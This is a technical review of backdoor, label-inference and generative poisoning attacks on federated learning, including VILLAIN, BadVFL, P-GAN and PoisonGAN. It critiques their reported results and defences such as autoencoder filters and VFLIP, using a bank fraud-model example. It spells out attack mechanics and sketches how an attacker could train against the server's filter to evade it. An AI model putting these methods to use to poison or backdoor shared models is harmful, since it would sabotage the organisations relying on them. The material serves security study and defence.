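The backdoor is largely in the attacker's own bottom model, which limits its use. Because the label holder only adds up the scores, a dishonest company that runs its own software could skip the procedure and, at inference, send a very large score for the class it wants. Label replacement makes more sense for someone who can tamper with training once and afterwards controls only the data, such as an employee whose accomplice makes the payments.

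As a defence, Liu and colleagues had the label holder train on disguised labels that spread each true class over several others, then translate the predictions back. This blocked both inference and replacement in their experiments. They note that it is not designed for an attacker who already has labelled records, as in model completion.

### VILLAIN

VILLAIN attacks systems with a top model and puts the backdoor there. The attacker starts with one known record $t$ of the target class and tests other records against it by swapping embeddings. When record $i$ comes up in training, he sends its true embedding $h_i$ and notes the gradient $g_i$ that comes back. The next time it comes up he sends $h_t$ instead and gets $\hat{g}_i$. He concludes that $i$ belongs to the target class if

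$$\frac{\lVert \hat{g}_i \rVert}{\lVert g_i \rVert} \le a \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert g_i \rVert \le b,$$

for two thresholds $a$ and $b$. If both records belong to the same class, the swap should hardly raise the loss, so the gradient stays small. The second condition keeps only records that the top model already classified with confidence. To disturb the training less, the attacker also trains a classifier that picks the most promising records to test, 14 out of each batch of 128 on CIFAR-10.

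He then adds a trigger $E$ to the embeddings of the records he has identified:

$$\hat{h}_i = h_i + E, \qquad E = M \odot (\beta \Delta), \qquad \Delta = (+\delta, +\delta, -\delta, -\delta, \dots).$$

The mask $M$ is a vector with a 1 at each of the $m$ coordinates that carry the trigger and a 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The attacker chooses the $m$ coordinates that vary most from record to record, where a change is hardest to notice. $\delta$ is the average standard deviation of those coordinates. $\beta$ sets the magnitude and is 0.4 by default, so each chosen coordinate moves by about 0.4 standard deviations, a change that would be unremarkable in any single coordinate.

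The shifts in the coordinates are easier to detect together than individually. If the coordinates varied independently and by equal amounts, a bank that knew the pattern could add them up with matching signs, and the trigger would shift that sum by $\beta\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations. The shift would be 1.6 standard deviations for 16 coordinates and 3.2 for all 64 in the experiments' embeddings. But the bank doesn't know the pattern and would have to find it.

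During training, the attacker randomly drops part of the mask and scales the trigger by a factor between 0.6 and 1.2, so that the top model doesn't depend on one exact version of the trigger. He poisons 1% of the embeddings. Bai and colleagues reported the results below for two participants who each held half the features. The first column of figures is the share of the records the attacker picked that belonged to the target class.

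| Dataset | Correct picks | Attack success | Main-task accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 94.0% | 100.0% | 95.8% → 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.7% | 78.3% → 76.9% |
| ImageNette (photographs) | 90.4% | 92.8% | 71.6% → 71.5% |
| CINIC-10 | 93.2% | 99.6% | 62.1% → 62.8% |
| Bank Marketing | 94.1% | 97.8% | 91.0% → 90.6% |
| Give-Me-Some-Credit | 95.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% → 78.4% |

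VILLAIN's trigger seems to matter more to the attack's success than its label inference. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 79.0% when VILLAIN's trigger was used with the less accurate labels from model completion, but only 23.7% when VILLAIN's inferred labels were used with a fixed pattern that overwrites part of the embedding.

The attack succeeds less often as more participants divide the features and the attacker's share shrinks. On CIFAR-10, its success rate was 98.6% with four participants, 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with sixteen. On the consumer credit data, it fell to 66.2% with six participants. This decline gives little protection to a consortium of three or four companies.

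Bai and colleagues also tested defences. Adding enough noise to the gradients made label inference less accurate but also hurt the main task. Smoothing the embeddings did worse. At the strongest setting, it lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 68.2%, and the backdoor still worked 95.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues later compared P-GAN with VILLAIN and label replacement.

### BadVFL and an independent re-test

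Researchers use the name BadVFL for two different attacks from 2023, both of which put the trigger in the attacker's features. Naseri and colleagues (2023) present one in *BadVFL*, which the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted for 2024, and Xuan and colleagues (2023) present the other in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning*. According to Zhao and colleagues, Naseri's attacker must know all the classes and infers labels from its own embeddings, while Xuan's attacker needs one record known to belong to the target class and uses the gradients.

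In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues published a re-test of nine attacks under identical conditions, on CIFAR-10 and on five datasets whose features divide naturally between parties. The table gives success rates for six of the attacks, averaged over target classes. The first row is calculated for a model that ignores the trigger. Each of its predictions still matches one of the possible targets, so with ten classes the average is about 10%.

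| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Satellite | KUHAR | Vehicle | NUSWIDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger has no effect | 10.0% | 25.0% | 5.6% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| VILLAIN | 10.0% | 15.1% | 0.0% | 40.9% | 55.3% |
| BadVFL (Naseri) | 15.5% | 7.9% | 5.3% | 36.6% | 49.9% |
| BadVFL (Xuan) | 57.2% | 26.2% | 6.8% | 93.3% | 99.2% |
| LFBA | 26.3% | 21.1% | 7.9% | 95.1% | 98.4% |
| BackSplitVFL | 88.0% | 100.0% | 72.1% | 87.6% | 82.0% |
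| LMP | 92.0% | 69.4% | 36.4% | 96.2% | 100.0% |

VILLAIN fell from 98.7% on CIFAR-10 to no measurable effect. On KUHAR it also cut main-task accuracy from 62.9% to 12.4%, a drop large enough for any bank to notice. Zhao and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to earlier tests that ran each attack in a set-up that favoured it, and report that a different optimiser or one more layer can change the outcome. Timing may also matter. They found that the gradients separate the classes only early in training, but VILLAIN's attacker waits out the first epochs because training is still unstable, which could leave only a narrow window for the attack.

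The re-test doesn't prove that VILLAIN fails in general, since a re-implementation can fall short of the original (Zhao and colleagues say they contacted the original researchers where results didn't match). But the attacker can't choose the bank's optimiser or the depth of its top model, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to an average deployment. Backdoors are still a risk, because BackSplitVFL and LMP (which appeared in November 2025), both of which put their triggers in the embeddings, worked far more often than chance on every dataset in the table. These two attacks held up best in the re-test, but they need several known records of the target class, while VILLAIN needs only one.

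Even accurate labels don't guarantee success, though. LFBA failed on Satellite even with the true labels. On Vehicle, making the labels 20% worse could lower its success rate by more than 25 points. Another of the nine attacks, BAEVFL, fell from 100% success to zero in one epoch on Vehicle and was back at 100% two epochs later. A success rate measured only at the end of training may therefore depend a good deal on luck.

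Zhao and colleagues go further and argue that no existing attack is feasible for a participant who knows nothing about the task, not even the number of classes. The shop knows more than that because it sees chargebacks, but the condition fits a data supplier that never learns what happened to its customers. They suggest that such a supplier might sort the records into clusters, plant a separate trigger for each cluster, and find out after deployment what each trigger does.

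Their results on stealth are more encouraging for the bank. They scored how unusual each embedding was in size and distribution. For effective attacks, the score separated poisoned embeddings from clean ones nearly perfectly (an area under the ROC curve close to 1.0, where 0.5 is chance). The area dropped to between 0.6 and 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time. The bank can compare a company's embeddings with others from the same company, which addresses Bai and colleagues' argument that outlier detection can't single out a malicious participant because the participants' features differ. Nobody had designed the nine attacks to beat this score, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

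### Newer attacks and defences

Some recent attacks avoid relying on information that a label holder could withhold. In *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks on Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), several malicious participants work together and infer labels without using the server's gradients, so adding noise to the gradients doesn't stop them, though it stops rival attacks that depend on gradients. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) proposes a backdoor with no added trigger, which would leave a defender without a foreign pattern to look for. *LEA* (2026) introduces a label inference attack based on enumerating labels. Its comparison of earlier methods includes one that requires knowing only how the labels are distributed, which is much easier to learn than the label of any one record.

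The defences have improved too, though unevenly. Zhao and colleagues tested eight, including GBD, a detector from November 2025 that works at prediction time. On the Vehicle dataset, GBD reduced the attacks' average success rate from 73.7% to 37.6% and lowered accuracy by 2.6 points. On NUSWIDE, it reduced the success rate only from 82.8% to 71.8% and lowered accuracy by about four points. VFLIP, which tries to repair suspicious embeddings, lowered accuracy far more on both datasets.

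### Adversarial dominating inputs

A participant can also force an answer without having poisoned anything. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2023, show that typical vertical systems have adversarial dominating inputs. These are inputs from one participant that push the joint prediction where he wants it and leave the others with almost no say. With two participants, $x^*$ is such an input if

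$$F\big(f_1(x^*) \oplus f_2(x_2)\big) = \tau$$

for nearly any input $x_2$ from the other one, where $\tau$ is the answer the attacker wants.

This is an evasion attack, in which the attacker looks for weak spots in an honestly trained model. Pang and colleagues construct the attacker's inputs with gradients and also search for them by fuzz testing, which means repeatedly changing an input and watching the result. The search is guided by a saliency score, which measures how much the other participants' inputs still affect the prediction.

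The attack can distort rewards as well as predictions. Federations often reward participants for how much they contribute, so if the shop's inputs dominate the prediction, the payment company appears to contribute nothing and loses its share.

The bank could look for such inputs by keeping the shop's embedding for a payment, replacing the other companies' embeddings with ones from different payments, and checking whether the answer ever changes. But an honest company's embedding can sometimes determine the answer alone too. If the payment company recognises a device from a hundred earlier frauds, its embedding should outweigh the rest, and the bank would need to look at the payment itself to distinguish this from an attack.

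## Poisoning a vertical federated model with a generative network

Some participants would rather make the joint model worse overall than plant a trigger in it. For example, a shop that loses sales because the bank keeps blocking its payments might want the fraud model to perform so badly that the bank stops using it. P-GAN, which Chen and colleagues presented at the IEEE International Conference on Communications in 2024, can be used for this purpose. The attacker alters a fifth of his training records to make the top model generally worse at its task.

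A GAN produces the alterations. A generator learns to mislead a model by trying samples on it and adjusting, thousands of times over, but the shop can't run the bank's top model even once. Chen and colleagues therefore have the attacker train a surrogate, an imitation of the top model, and then train the generator against the surrogate.

### Training the surrogate on a few labels

The attacker takes part honestly at first. In the experiments, he copied his bottom model after the fifth pass over the training data and put a classification layer on top. By then, the bottom model had learned something about which records belong together from the label holder's gradients. Fu and colleagues used the same method in their model completion attack, but only after training ended.

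To finish the surrogate, the attacker has between 10 and 320 labelled records and tens of thousands of unlabelled ones. Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, give a way to learn from both. The model sees two altered copies of each unlabelled image, one with a flip or a small shift and one with heavy distortions. It classifies the mild copy. If it gives one class a probability above a threshold $\tau$, that class becomes a provisional label, and the model trains to give the same answer for the distorted copy. With $f_s$ for the surrogate, the loss is

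$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sur}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\big(y_b, f_s(\alpha(x_b))\big) + \frac{\lambda_u}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbb{1}\big[\max q_b > \tau\big]\; H\big(\hat{q}_b, f_s(A(u_b))\big).$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy, $\alpha$ the mild alteration and $A$ the heavy one. Each batch has $B$ labelled records $x_b$ with labels $y_b$, and $\mu B$ unlabelled records $u_b$. The vector $q_b$ holds the surrogate's probabilities for the mild copy of $u_b$, and $\hat{q}_b$ is the most probable class. Sohn and colleagues set the threshold $\tau$ to 0.95, $\mu$ to 7 and the weight $\lambda_u$ to 1. Few predictions pass the threshold early in training, so the model learns mostly from the true labels at first, then mostly from the provisional ones as it grows more confident.

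Chen and colleagues measured how often the surrogate classified images correctly, on the training set and on new images:

| Known labels | MNIST, training / new | CIFAR-10, training / new | CIFAR-100, training / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.4% / 51.1% | 63.2% / 53.7% | 52.8% / 42.5% |
| 40 | 68.6% / 57.6% | 79.1% / 61.9% | 61.6% / 49.7% |
| 160 | 78.9% / 63.1% | 87.2% / 68.1% | 74.2% / 59.3% |
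| 320 | 79.5% / 64.6% | 88.4% / 69.5% | 75.3% / 60.7% |

Accuracy on the training set matters more here because the attacker will poison those records. With 40 labels, the CIFAR-10 surrogate's accuracy came within about a point of what Fu and colleagues achieved by model completion, which makes that column look credible.

The CIFAR-100 column doesn't make sense. The dataset has 100 classes of equal size, so ten labels can cover at most ten of them. The surrogate can't learn to name the other ninety, because its provisional labels come from its own predictions. It should be right about 10% of the time at best, not 52.8%. The figures would make more sense if the attacker had that many labels *per class*. But then 320 would mean 32,000 labels, and 160, which Chen and colleagues call a small fraction of the dataset, would mean 16,000 out of 50,000 to 60,000. For comparison, Sohn and colleagues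 used 400 labels and whole images to reach about 51% on new CIFAR-100 images. Either the label counts or the accuracies are probably wrong, so this column isn't good evidence that a handful of labels is enough for a task with many classes.

FixMatch is also hard to apply to a shop's data, because it depends on changes that leave the label alone. A flipped photograph of a dog still shows a dog, but a payment record can't be flipped, and shifting its fields by one column produces nonsense. Sohn and colleagues suggest replacing the heavy distortions with methods that work on any kind of data, such as MixUp, which blends two records. Nobody seems to have tried this for P-GAN.

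### Training the generator

The generator is a small convolutional network, with three layers that compress and three that expand. It receives the embedding of a local record together with random noise $z$, and outputs a perturbation of the same size as the record. The attacker adds the two:

$$x_{\text{poi}} = x + G(x, z).$$

He then runs $x_{\text{poi}}$ through his bottom model and sends the embedding as usual. Chen and colleagues print the loss for this stage as

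$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H\big(f_s(x_{\text{poi}}), \text{target}\big)}_{\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}} + \lambda_{\text{GAN}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_r\, \mathbb{E}_x[G(x)],$$

where

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D(x + G(x)))].$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ rewards perturbations that mislead the surrogate. It has a weight of 1, so the two $\lambda$s set how much weight the attacker gives to disguise relative to damage. $\lambda_{\text{GAN}}$ multiplies the GAN loss, which trains the generator against a discriminator $D$ that tries to tell poisoned records from clean ones. $\lambda_r$ multiplies a term meant to penalise large perturbations.

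Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, had already used a loss with these three parts for an evasion attack, AdvGAN. Chen and colleagues don't cite this paper, but it helps make sense of their formula, which can't be implemented exactly as printed.

The "target" in $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is undefined. If it is a wrong class the attacker has picked, minimising the loss does what he wants. If it is the true class, minimising the loss makes the surrogate better at recognising poisoned records, so the term needs a minus sign. Xiao and colleagues give both versions, and use the minus sign when the attacker only wants the answer to be wrong. The version with the minus sign fits P-GAN's stated aim better, but the attacker knows so few labels that he would have to take most of the "true" classes from the surrogate itself.

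In a GAN, the discriminator should raise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}$ while the generator lowers it. P-GAN's algorithm, as printed, updates both networks "with total loss", but a discriminator that lowered this loss would learn to misclassify real and generated samples.

The size term lacks a norm. $G(x)$ is a whole image of changes, so its average over records is another image, not a number that can be minimised. Averaging over the pixels as well would not fix this. A perturbation that adds 0.5 to half the pixels and subtracts 0.5 from the rest would average zero, and one that darkened every pixel would make the term negative, which minimisation would favour. The attacker's stated goal, which minimises $\lVert r \rVert$, suggests that the intended term is $\lVert G(x) \rVert$. AdvGAN uses $\max(0, \lVert G(x) \rVert_2 - c)$, which penalises only perturbations whose norm exceeds a limit $c$.

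These may all be mistakes in the paper rather than in the code, but they matter for the test that varied the two weights on MNIST. Raising $\lambda_r$ had the expected result, with less damage to the top model and poison that was harder for the server's filter to detect. Raising $\lambda_{\text{GAN}}$ gave larger perturbations, more damage and easier detection, which is odd for a term that should make poisoned records look genuine. The greater damage has a precedent in an AdvGAN test on MNIST, where adding the GAN term raised the attack success rate from 91.1% to 98.3%. But those perturbations all had to stay within the same bound, so that test doesn't explain why P-GAN's grew.

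The usual reason for using a generator is speed. Xiao and colleagues' generator took under 0.01 seconds to process 1,000 images, while a method that optimises each image separately took more than three hours. A much simpler method, which takes one step along the sign of the gradient, took 0.06 seconds. P-GAN's experiments include neither this simple method nor random noise, so they can't show how much of the damage is due to the GAN.

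### From misleading a surrogate to damaging a model

A record that misleads the surrogate is an evasion sample. P-GAN uses such records as training data, but it isn't obvious that they would poison the model, because the server still holds the correct labels. Defenders do something very similar in adversarial training, where they train a model on perturbed samples with correct labels to make it harder to fool. Xiao and colleagues mention that a generator like theirs could speed this up.

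In P-GAN's experiments, the perturbed records lower performance on clean data. This is probably because the attacker keeps sending the top model embeddings that look like one class but are paired with the label for another, so the model learns a poor mapping from the attacker's half of the input. If so, much of the harm may come from losing the attacker's contribution. A run in which the honest participant trained with the server alone would show how much, but the paper doesn't report one. The comparison matters to the bank because, if the model with the shop is no better than the model without it, the bank can drop the shop and lose at most the benefit of the shop's data and the cost of rebuilding.

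The attack also assumes that what misleads the surrogate will mislead the real model. This assumption often failed in the AdvGAN experiments on CIFAR-10. A generator trained against a fixed surrogate succeeded only 10.3% and 13.3% of the time on two target networks. The rates rose to 78.5% and 81.8% when the attacker could keep querying the target and updating his surrogate. P-GAN's surrogate is fixed, and its attacker makes no queries. It does help him that his surrogate was built from a bottom model in the real system, and that any wrong answer will do, whereas AdvGAN's attacker needed a specific one. However, the bottom model keeps changing after the fifth pass, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure how well the perturbations transferred to the real model.

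### The filter on embeddings

The "anomaly detection" in the paper's title refers to the server's filter, not to the top model, which classifies pictures.

For each record, the server joins the participants' embeddings end to end into one vector $h_i$ with $d$ entries. It groups these vectors by true label, runs them through a deep autoencoder (seven layers in the experiments), and measures the reconstruction error

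$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\big(h_{ij} - \hat{h}_{ij}\big)^2}.$$

The server trains the top model on record $i$ only if $s_i$ is below the threshold $t_{y_i}$ for that record's label. Chen and colleagues don't explain how they chose the thresholds.

Grouping by label is a good idea against this attack in particular. A poisoned picture of a dog whose embedding resembles a cat's would pass unnoticed in a group with mixed labels, but it stands out among dogs. The better the generator misleads the surrogate, the more its output should stand out. Making the poisoned images look real doesn't help the attacker much either, because the discriminator compares raw images and the filter doesn't use them.

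Joining the embeddings dilutes the error in the attacker's part. Suppose every participant's part normally has the same error and the attacker's part has twice that. With two equal participants, the error for the whole vector rises by a factor of $\sqrt{(4+1)/2} \approx 1.58$. With eight, it rises by only $\sqrt{(4+7)/8} \approx 1.17$, which a threshold could easily miss. But an autoencoder that sees the whole vector can learn which parts belong together, which it couldn't learn from the attacker's part alone.

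Imbalanced data would also be a problem for a bank. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, but if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a million payments contain only a thousand frauds from which to learn what a normal fraud looks like. New kinds of fraud would have the largest errors, so the filter might discard the cases the bank most needs to learn from.

### How much the filter recovers

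In the main experiments the attacker was one of two participants, held half of every image and poisoned 20% of his records, so a fifth of all training samples carried poison. Chen and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the images assigned to a class belong there) with recall (how many of the class's images the model finds). The last column is a calculation from their figures:

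$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{F_{\text{filtered}} - F_{\text{poisoned}}}{F_{\text{clean}} - F_{\text{poisoned}}}.$$

| Dataset | Clean training | Poisoned | Poisoned, with filter | Lost F1 recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9723 | 0.8243 | 0.9157 | 62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9451 | 0.8091 | 0.8883 | 58% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.7248 | 0.5962 | 0.6422 | 36% |

The filter recovers somewhat more than half of the lost performance on the two easier datasets and about a third on the hardest. The MNIST score of 0.9157 is still respectable for a classifier, but it is 0.084 short of perfect, three times the shortfall after clean training. The filter may do worst on CIFAR-100 because that dataset has about a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, which gives the autoencoder much less to learn from in each group.

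The remaining loss may arise because some poisoned records get past the filter, or because the filter removes too many clean ones. Distinguishing these causes would require the shares of poisoned and clean records removed, which the table doesn't include. The scores also come without error bars or any mention of repeated runs.

These scores are also hard to compare with those from other papers. The clean CIFAR-10 model here scores 0.945, while the clean models of Bai and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues, also with two participants, scored below 80% in accuracy. Because the starting levels differ so much, a fall of 14 points isn't equivalent across these papers.

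### Varying the attacker's means

Chen and colleagues also changed the attacker's share of the features, the amount of poison and the number of labels he knew.

P-GAN did more damage as the attacker's share of each image grew, and the F1 score stayed low once that share exceeded half. It was more effective than label replacement, the gradient-swapping attack of Liu and colleagues, throughout this test. The filter reduced the damage at every share.

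The amount of poison ranged from 0% to 20% in steps of two percentage points. The score fell as the poison increased, but more slowly with the filter on. *Vertical Federated Learning for Effectiveness, Security, Applicability* (2024), a survey, warns that the detector might struggle with a high proportion of poison. This is a serious limitation because the attacker decides how many of his own records to alter and could exceed 20%. If he poisoned 80%, the autoencoder would learn that poison is normal and might reject the clean records. In *VFLIP*, Cho, Han and colleagues (2024) tested their own defence against backdoor attackers who poisoned up to 90% of the records available to them.

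P-GAN also did more harm when the attacker knew more labels. The published account is inconsistent about whether this holds with the filter on. It says the filter's performance "gradually diminishes" as the attacker learns more labels, but concludes that P-GAN becomes "less effective" against it. The first statement makes more sense, since a better surrogate should produce more effective poison.

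Surrogate accuracy alone can't explain the loss in F1, however. At every label count the surrogate was less accurate for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, but F1 fell slightly more on MNIST (0.148 against 0.136).

### The comparison with backdoor attacks

Chen and colleagues conclude that P-GAN outperforms the state of the art, meaning label replacement and VILLAIN. The scores for those two follow, first without the filter and then with it. The share recovered is calculated as before.

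| Dataset | Label replacement | Recovered | VILLAIN | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.8522 → 0.9245 | 60% | 0.9029 → 0.9326 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8210 → 0.8779 | 46% | 0.8257 → 0.8994 | 62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.6083 → 0.6684 | 52% | 0.6294 → 0.6728 | 45% |

Without the filter, P-GAN produces the lowest F1 score on all three datasets. But VILLAIN is a backdoor attack that Bai and colleagues designed to lower F1 only slightly, so the comparison counts its success as a failure. The same applies to label replacement. A fair comparison would include attacks designed to lower F1, and the random noise mentioned above would be the easiest to try.

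VILLAIN did far more damage here, where F1 fell by about 12 points, than in its designers' experiments, where CIFAR-10 accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The amount of poison may explain the difference. Bai and colleagues poisoned 1% of the embeddings, and if Chen and colleagues gave every attack the same 20%, they ran VILLAIN far above its intended range. Heavy poisoning may not be the only cause, since Zhao and colleagues also found that VILLAIN cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 76.5% to 71.5%.

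The lead over label replacement is also small, at 0.012 on both CIFAR datasets. It disappears on CIFAR-10 once the filter is on, where label replacement leaves the model at 0.8779 and P-GAN leaves it at 0.8883. In its introduction to earlier work, the paper argues that a server can easily defend against label replacement because the embeddings and the labels don't match. The CIFAR-10 result counts against this argument, because the filter checks for that mismatch.

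The recovery figures for the two backdoors also don't show that the filter stopped them. The filter could restore most of the F1 score while a trigger still worked perfectly. Detecting this would require the attack success rate, which Chen and colleagues don't give.

### An attacker who knows about the filter

P-GAN's generator never trained against the filter that caught it. The 62%, 58% and 36% therefore describe an attacker who doesn't know, or doesn't care, how the server checks its data. He could easily do better. He would train an autoencoder $R$ on his own clean embeddings, grouped by the labels that his surrogate predicts, and add one more term to the generator's loss:

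$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} + \lambda_s\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert h_{\text{poi}} - R(h_{\text{poi}}) \rVert^2\big],$$

where $h_{\text{poi}}$ is the embedding of a poisoned record. The imitation would be imperfect, because the server's autoencoder also sees the honest participant's half. And the new term would pull against $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, since an embedding that looks normal for its true class is less likely to mislead anyone. The attack might end up quiet and nearly harmless, or it might not. No published experiment answers this.

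The attacker might also perturb embeddings instead of images. On a satellite dataset, Zhao and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the embeddings consistently worked better than those in the raw features, whether the attacker controlled half of the top model's input or a sixteenth. They suspect that the bottom model weakens a trigger that has to pass through it, and a P-GAN perturbation has to pass through it too.

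Cho and colleagues did test their later defence, VFLIP, against an attacker who knew how it worked. VFLIP also uses an autoencoder, but trains it to predict one participant's embedding from another's. At inference time, the server predicts the embedding under test from each of the other participants' embeddings, and each prediction that is too far off counts as a vote against it. With $N$ participants, the server rejects an embedding that has more than $N/2$ votes against it. P-GAN's set-up has only two participants, so rejection would take more than one vote, but an embedding can receive at most one, and the rule can't reject anything. With three participants, the server rejects an embedding only if both of the others count against it.

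VFLIP runs while the model is in use, but P-GAN's filter can't because it groups embeddings by their true label, which is unknown at that point. Labels may matter less than this suggests, though. Zhao and colleagues computed their score for suspicious embeddings with and without labels, and the two versions gave closely correlated measures of how detectable the backdoors were (up to 0.98). They did not test the score on poison that only lowers accuracy.

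### Attacks since 2024

No other group appears to have repeated P-GAN's experiments. Zhao and colleagues re-tested nine attacks in 2026, but all nine were backdoors and P-GAN was not among them. Meanwhile, researchers have found other ways to poison vertical federated models.

VeFIT, from *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), is the closest in aim, but its attacker acts at prediction time. On four datasets he lowered the label holder's accuracy by 34.49% on average, and on the two tasks with two classes he brought it down to nearly 50%, about the level of random guessing. Existing defences caught 29.28% of the tampered predictions on average. These figures assume that he tampers with every record he is asked about. Even so, a shop that only wants the fraud model to fail has little reason to use surrogates and generators during training if it can ruin the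 predictions later. The advantage of poisoning is that the damage stays in the top model after the attacker has gone.

P-GAN's surrogate may also be unnecessary for an attacker who keeps taking part in training, because he can already use the server's gradients to work out how to change an embedding. In each round of the attack in *HASSLE* (2025), the attacker replaces the embeddings of target-class records with one he has made, then improves it using the gradient the server returns. *HASSLE* reports a success rate above 85% with two participants. The attack aims to make the model give a prediction the attacker has chosen, so it isn't a direct replacement for P-GAN. Its results also come from the paper's own tests, and such results have held up badly for other attacks in this field. A surrogate would still let the attacker try as many perturbations as he likes without sending anything to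 the server.

Some newer attacks are designed to evade detectors. In the triggerless attack of *Is the Trigger Essential?*, the attacker answers a prediction request with an embedding typical of the class he wants, and adds Gaussian noise so that a label holder who inspects the embeddings won't keep seeing the same one. *VTarbel* (2025) describes an attack on vertical systems that already have a detector. It argues against poisoning because poisoned samples often lower the model's overall performance, and a label holder who notices may end the collaboration. This objection applies especially to P-GAN, though its attacker might consider ending the collaboration a success if the bank doesn't identify him as the cause.

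Another objection is that the attacker needs labels. *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* (IJCAI 2025) calls it impractical to require labelled images from the training domain, and P-GAN needs at least ten. The shop has labels from its chargebacks, but a supplier who never learns how a payment turned out could not complete the first stage.

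## Generated poison in horizontal federated learning

A malicious participant in a horizontal federation holds labelled records and receives the full model from the server every round. It therefore starts with an advantage over P-GAN's attacker, who has to guess most of the labels and imitate a top model without seeing it. A generator can still help the participant imitate records that only others hold, because the shared model has learned from those records. The generator can also produce poison that resembles genuine data, so that the resulting update looks ordinary to the server.

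### pGAN

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, showed how to generate such poison for a centrally trained classifier. Their method, pGAN, is a different attack from P-GAN. Earlier attacks searched for the poison that would most harm the model trained on it. Because every change to the poison changes the trained model, the attacker has to solve one optimisation inside another, which takes too much computation for deep networks.

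pGAN avoids this by training three networks together: a generator $G$, a discriminator $D$ and a classifier $C$ that stands in for the victim's. All the poison carries one label $y_p$, for example the digit 5. The objective is

$$\min_G \max_{D,C}\; \alpha V(D,G) + (1-\alpha)\, W(C,G),$$

where

$$V = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x \mid y_p)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z \mid y_p)))],$$

$$W = -\big(\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z[\ell_C(G(z \mid y_p))] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbb{E}_x[\ell_C(x)]\big).$$

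$V$ is the usual GAN objective, restricted to the class $y_p$. $W$ is the negative of the classifier's loss on training data, a fraction $\lambda$ of which is poison. The classifier trains on this mixture, as the victim would, while the generator is trained to produce points that $D$ classifies as genuine 5s and $C$ misclassifies.

The generator raises the classifier's loss on the poison itself. The attacker wants to increase the error on clean data, which the generator never measures, and hopes that hard-to-learn points will also make the classifier less accurate on other data.

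The weight $\alpha$ controls the trade-off between damaging the model and avoiding detection. At $\alpha = 1$ the method reduces to an ordinary GAN, and at $\alpha = 0$ the generator's objective doesn't account for detection. In a demonstration with two overlapping clouds of points, lowering $\alpha$ moved the poison from the middle of the class it was supposed to belong to towards the overlap. At $\alpha = 0$ the poison was far from the genuine points of that class.

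The main tests used two pairs of similar classes: the digits 3 and 5, and sneakers and ankle boots. The defender had 500 trusted images per class and discarded any training image that lay too far from its nearest neighbours among them, with the threshold set to keep 95% of genuine images. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 40% poison, the error on the digits rose from 2.5% to over 12%. The error on the shoes started at 4.75% and rose less. In the digit test, for every $\alpha$ of 0.1 or more, the filter discarded a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine images, because the generator avoids the unusual shapes found in real handwriting.

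Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that if an attack is too aggressive, most of its poisoned points can be detected as outliers. Their digit test doesn't support this, since even at $\alpha = 0$ the filter didn't reject a very large share of them. They suggest this is because a 3 labelled as a 5 is still fairly close to the real 5s. The trade-off between aggressiveness and detectability may therefore be milder when the two classes look alike, as fraudulent and genuine payments often do.

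The poison percentages are shares of all the data, so the poisoned share of the targeted class was much larger. Because the poison replaced genuine 5s, poison that made up 40% of all the data made up about 80% of everything labelled 5. In a test with all ten digits, 4% poison raised the share of 3s misread as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1% and hardly affected the overall error. If the poison replaced genuine 5s there too, it made up about two fifths of that class.

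The experiments also assume that the attacker knows the victim's model and all its training data, which Muñoz-González and colleagues call unrealistic in most practical cases. A participant in a horizontal federation receives the model but not the other participants' records, and it can replace 80% of a class only if it holds at least that share of the class.

### PoisonGAN

A participant that lacks the records it needs to poison the model might be able to generate them. *Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection System* (2021), a survey, reports that in 2019 Zhang and colleagues trained a GAN inside a federation until it cloned private data, then gave the generated records false labels. They followed this in 2020 with PoisonGAN.

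The attacker takes part normally at first and receives the global model. He uses a copy of it as the discriminator, which therefore starts with what the model has learned about each class from all the participants' records. He trains a generator against this discriminator, labels the output with the class he wants, and adds it to his own records. He then trains on the combined records and sends his update as usual, and each round the server sends back a global model that works better as a discriminator.

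In the fraud example, suppose the payment company wants the joint model to approve a kind of fraud that only the bank's cardholders have suffered. The company has no records of this fraud to mislabel, but it could try to generate some using the shared model. However, a fraud model has a single "fraud" class for many unrelated schemes, so a generator trained against it would probably produce whatever kind of fraud the model classifies most confidently, which may not be the kind the company wants.

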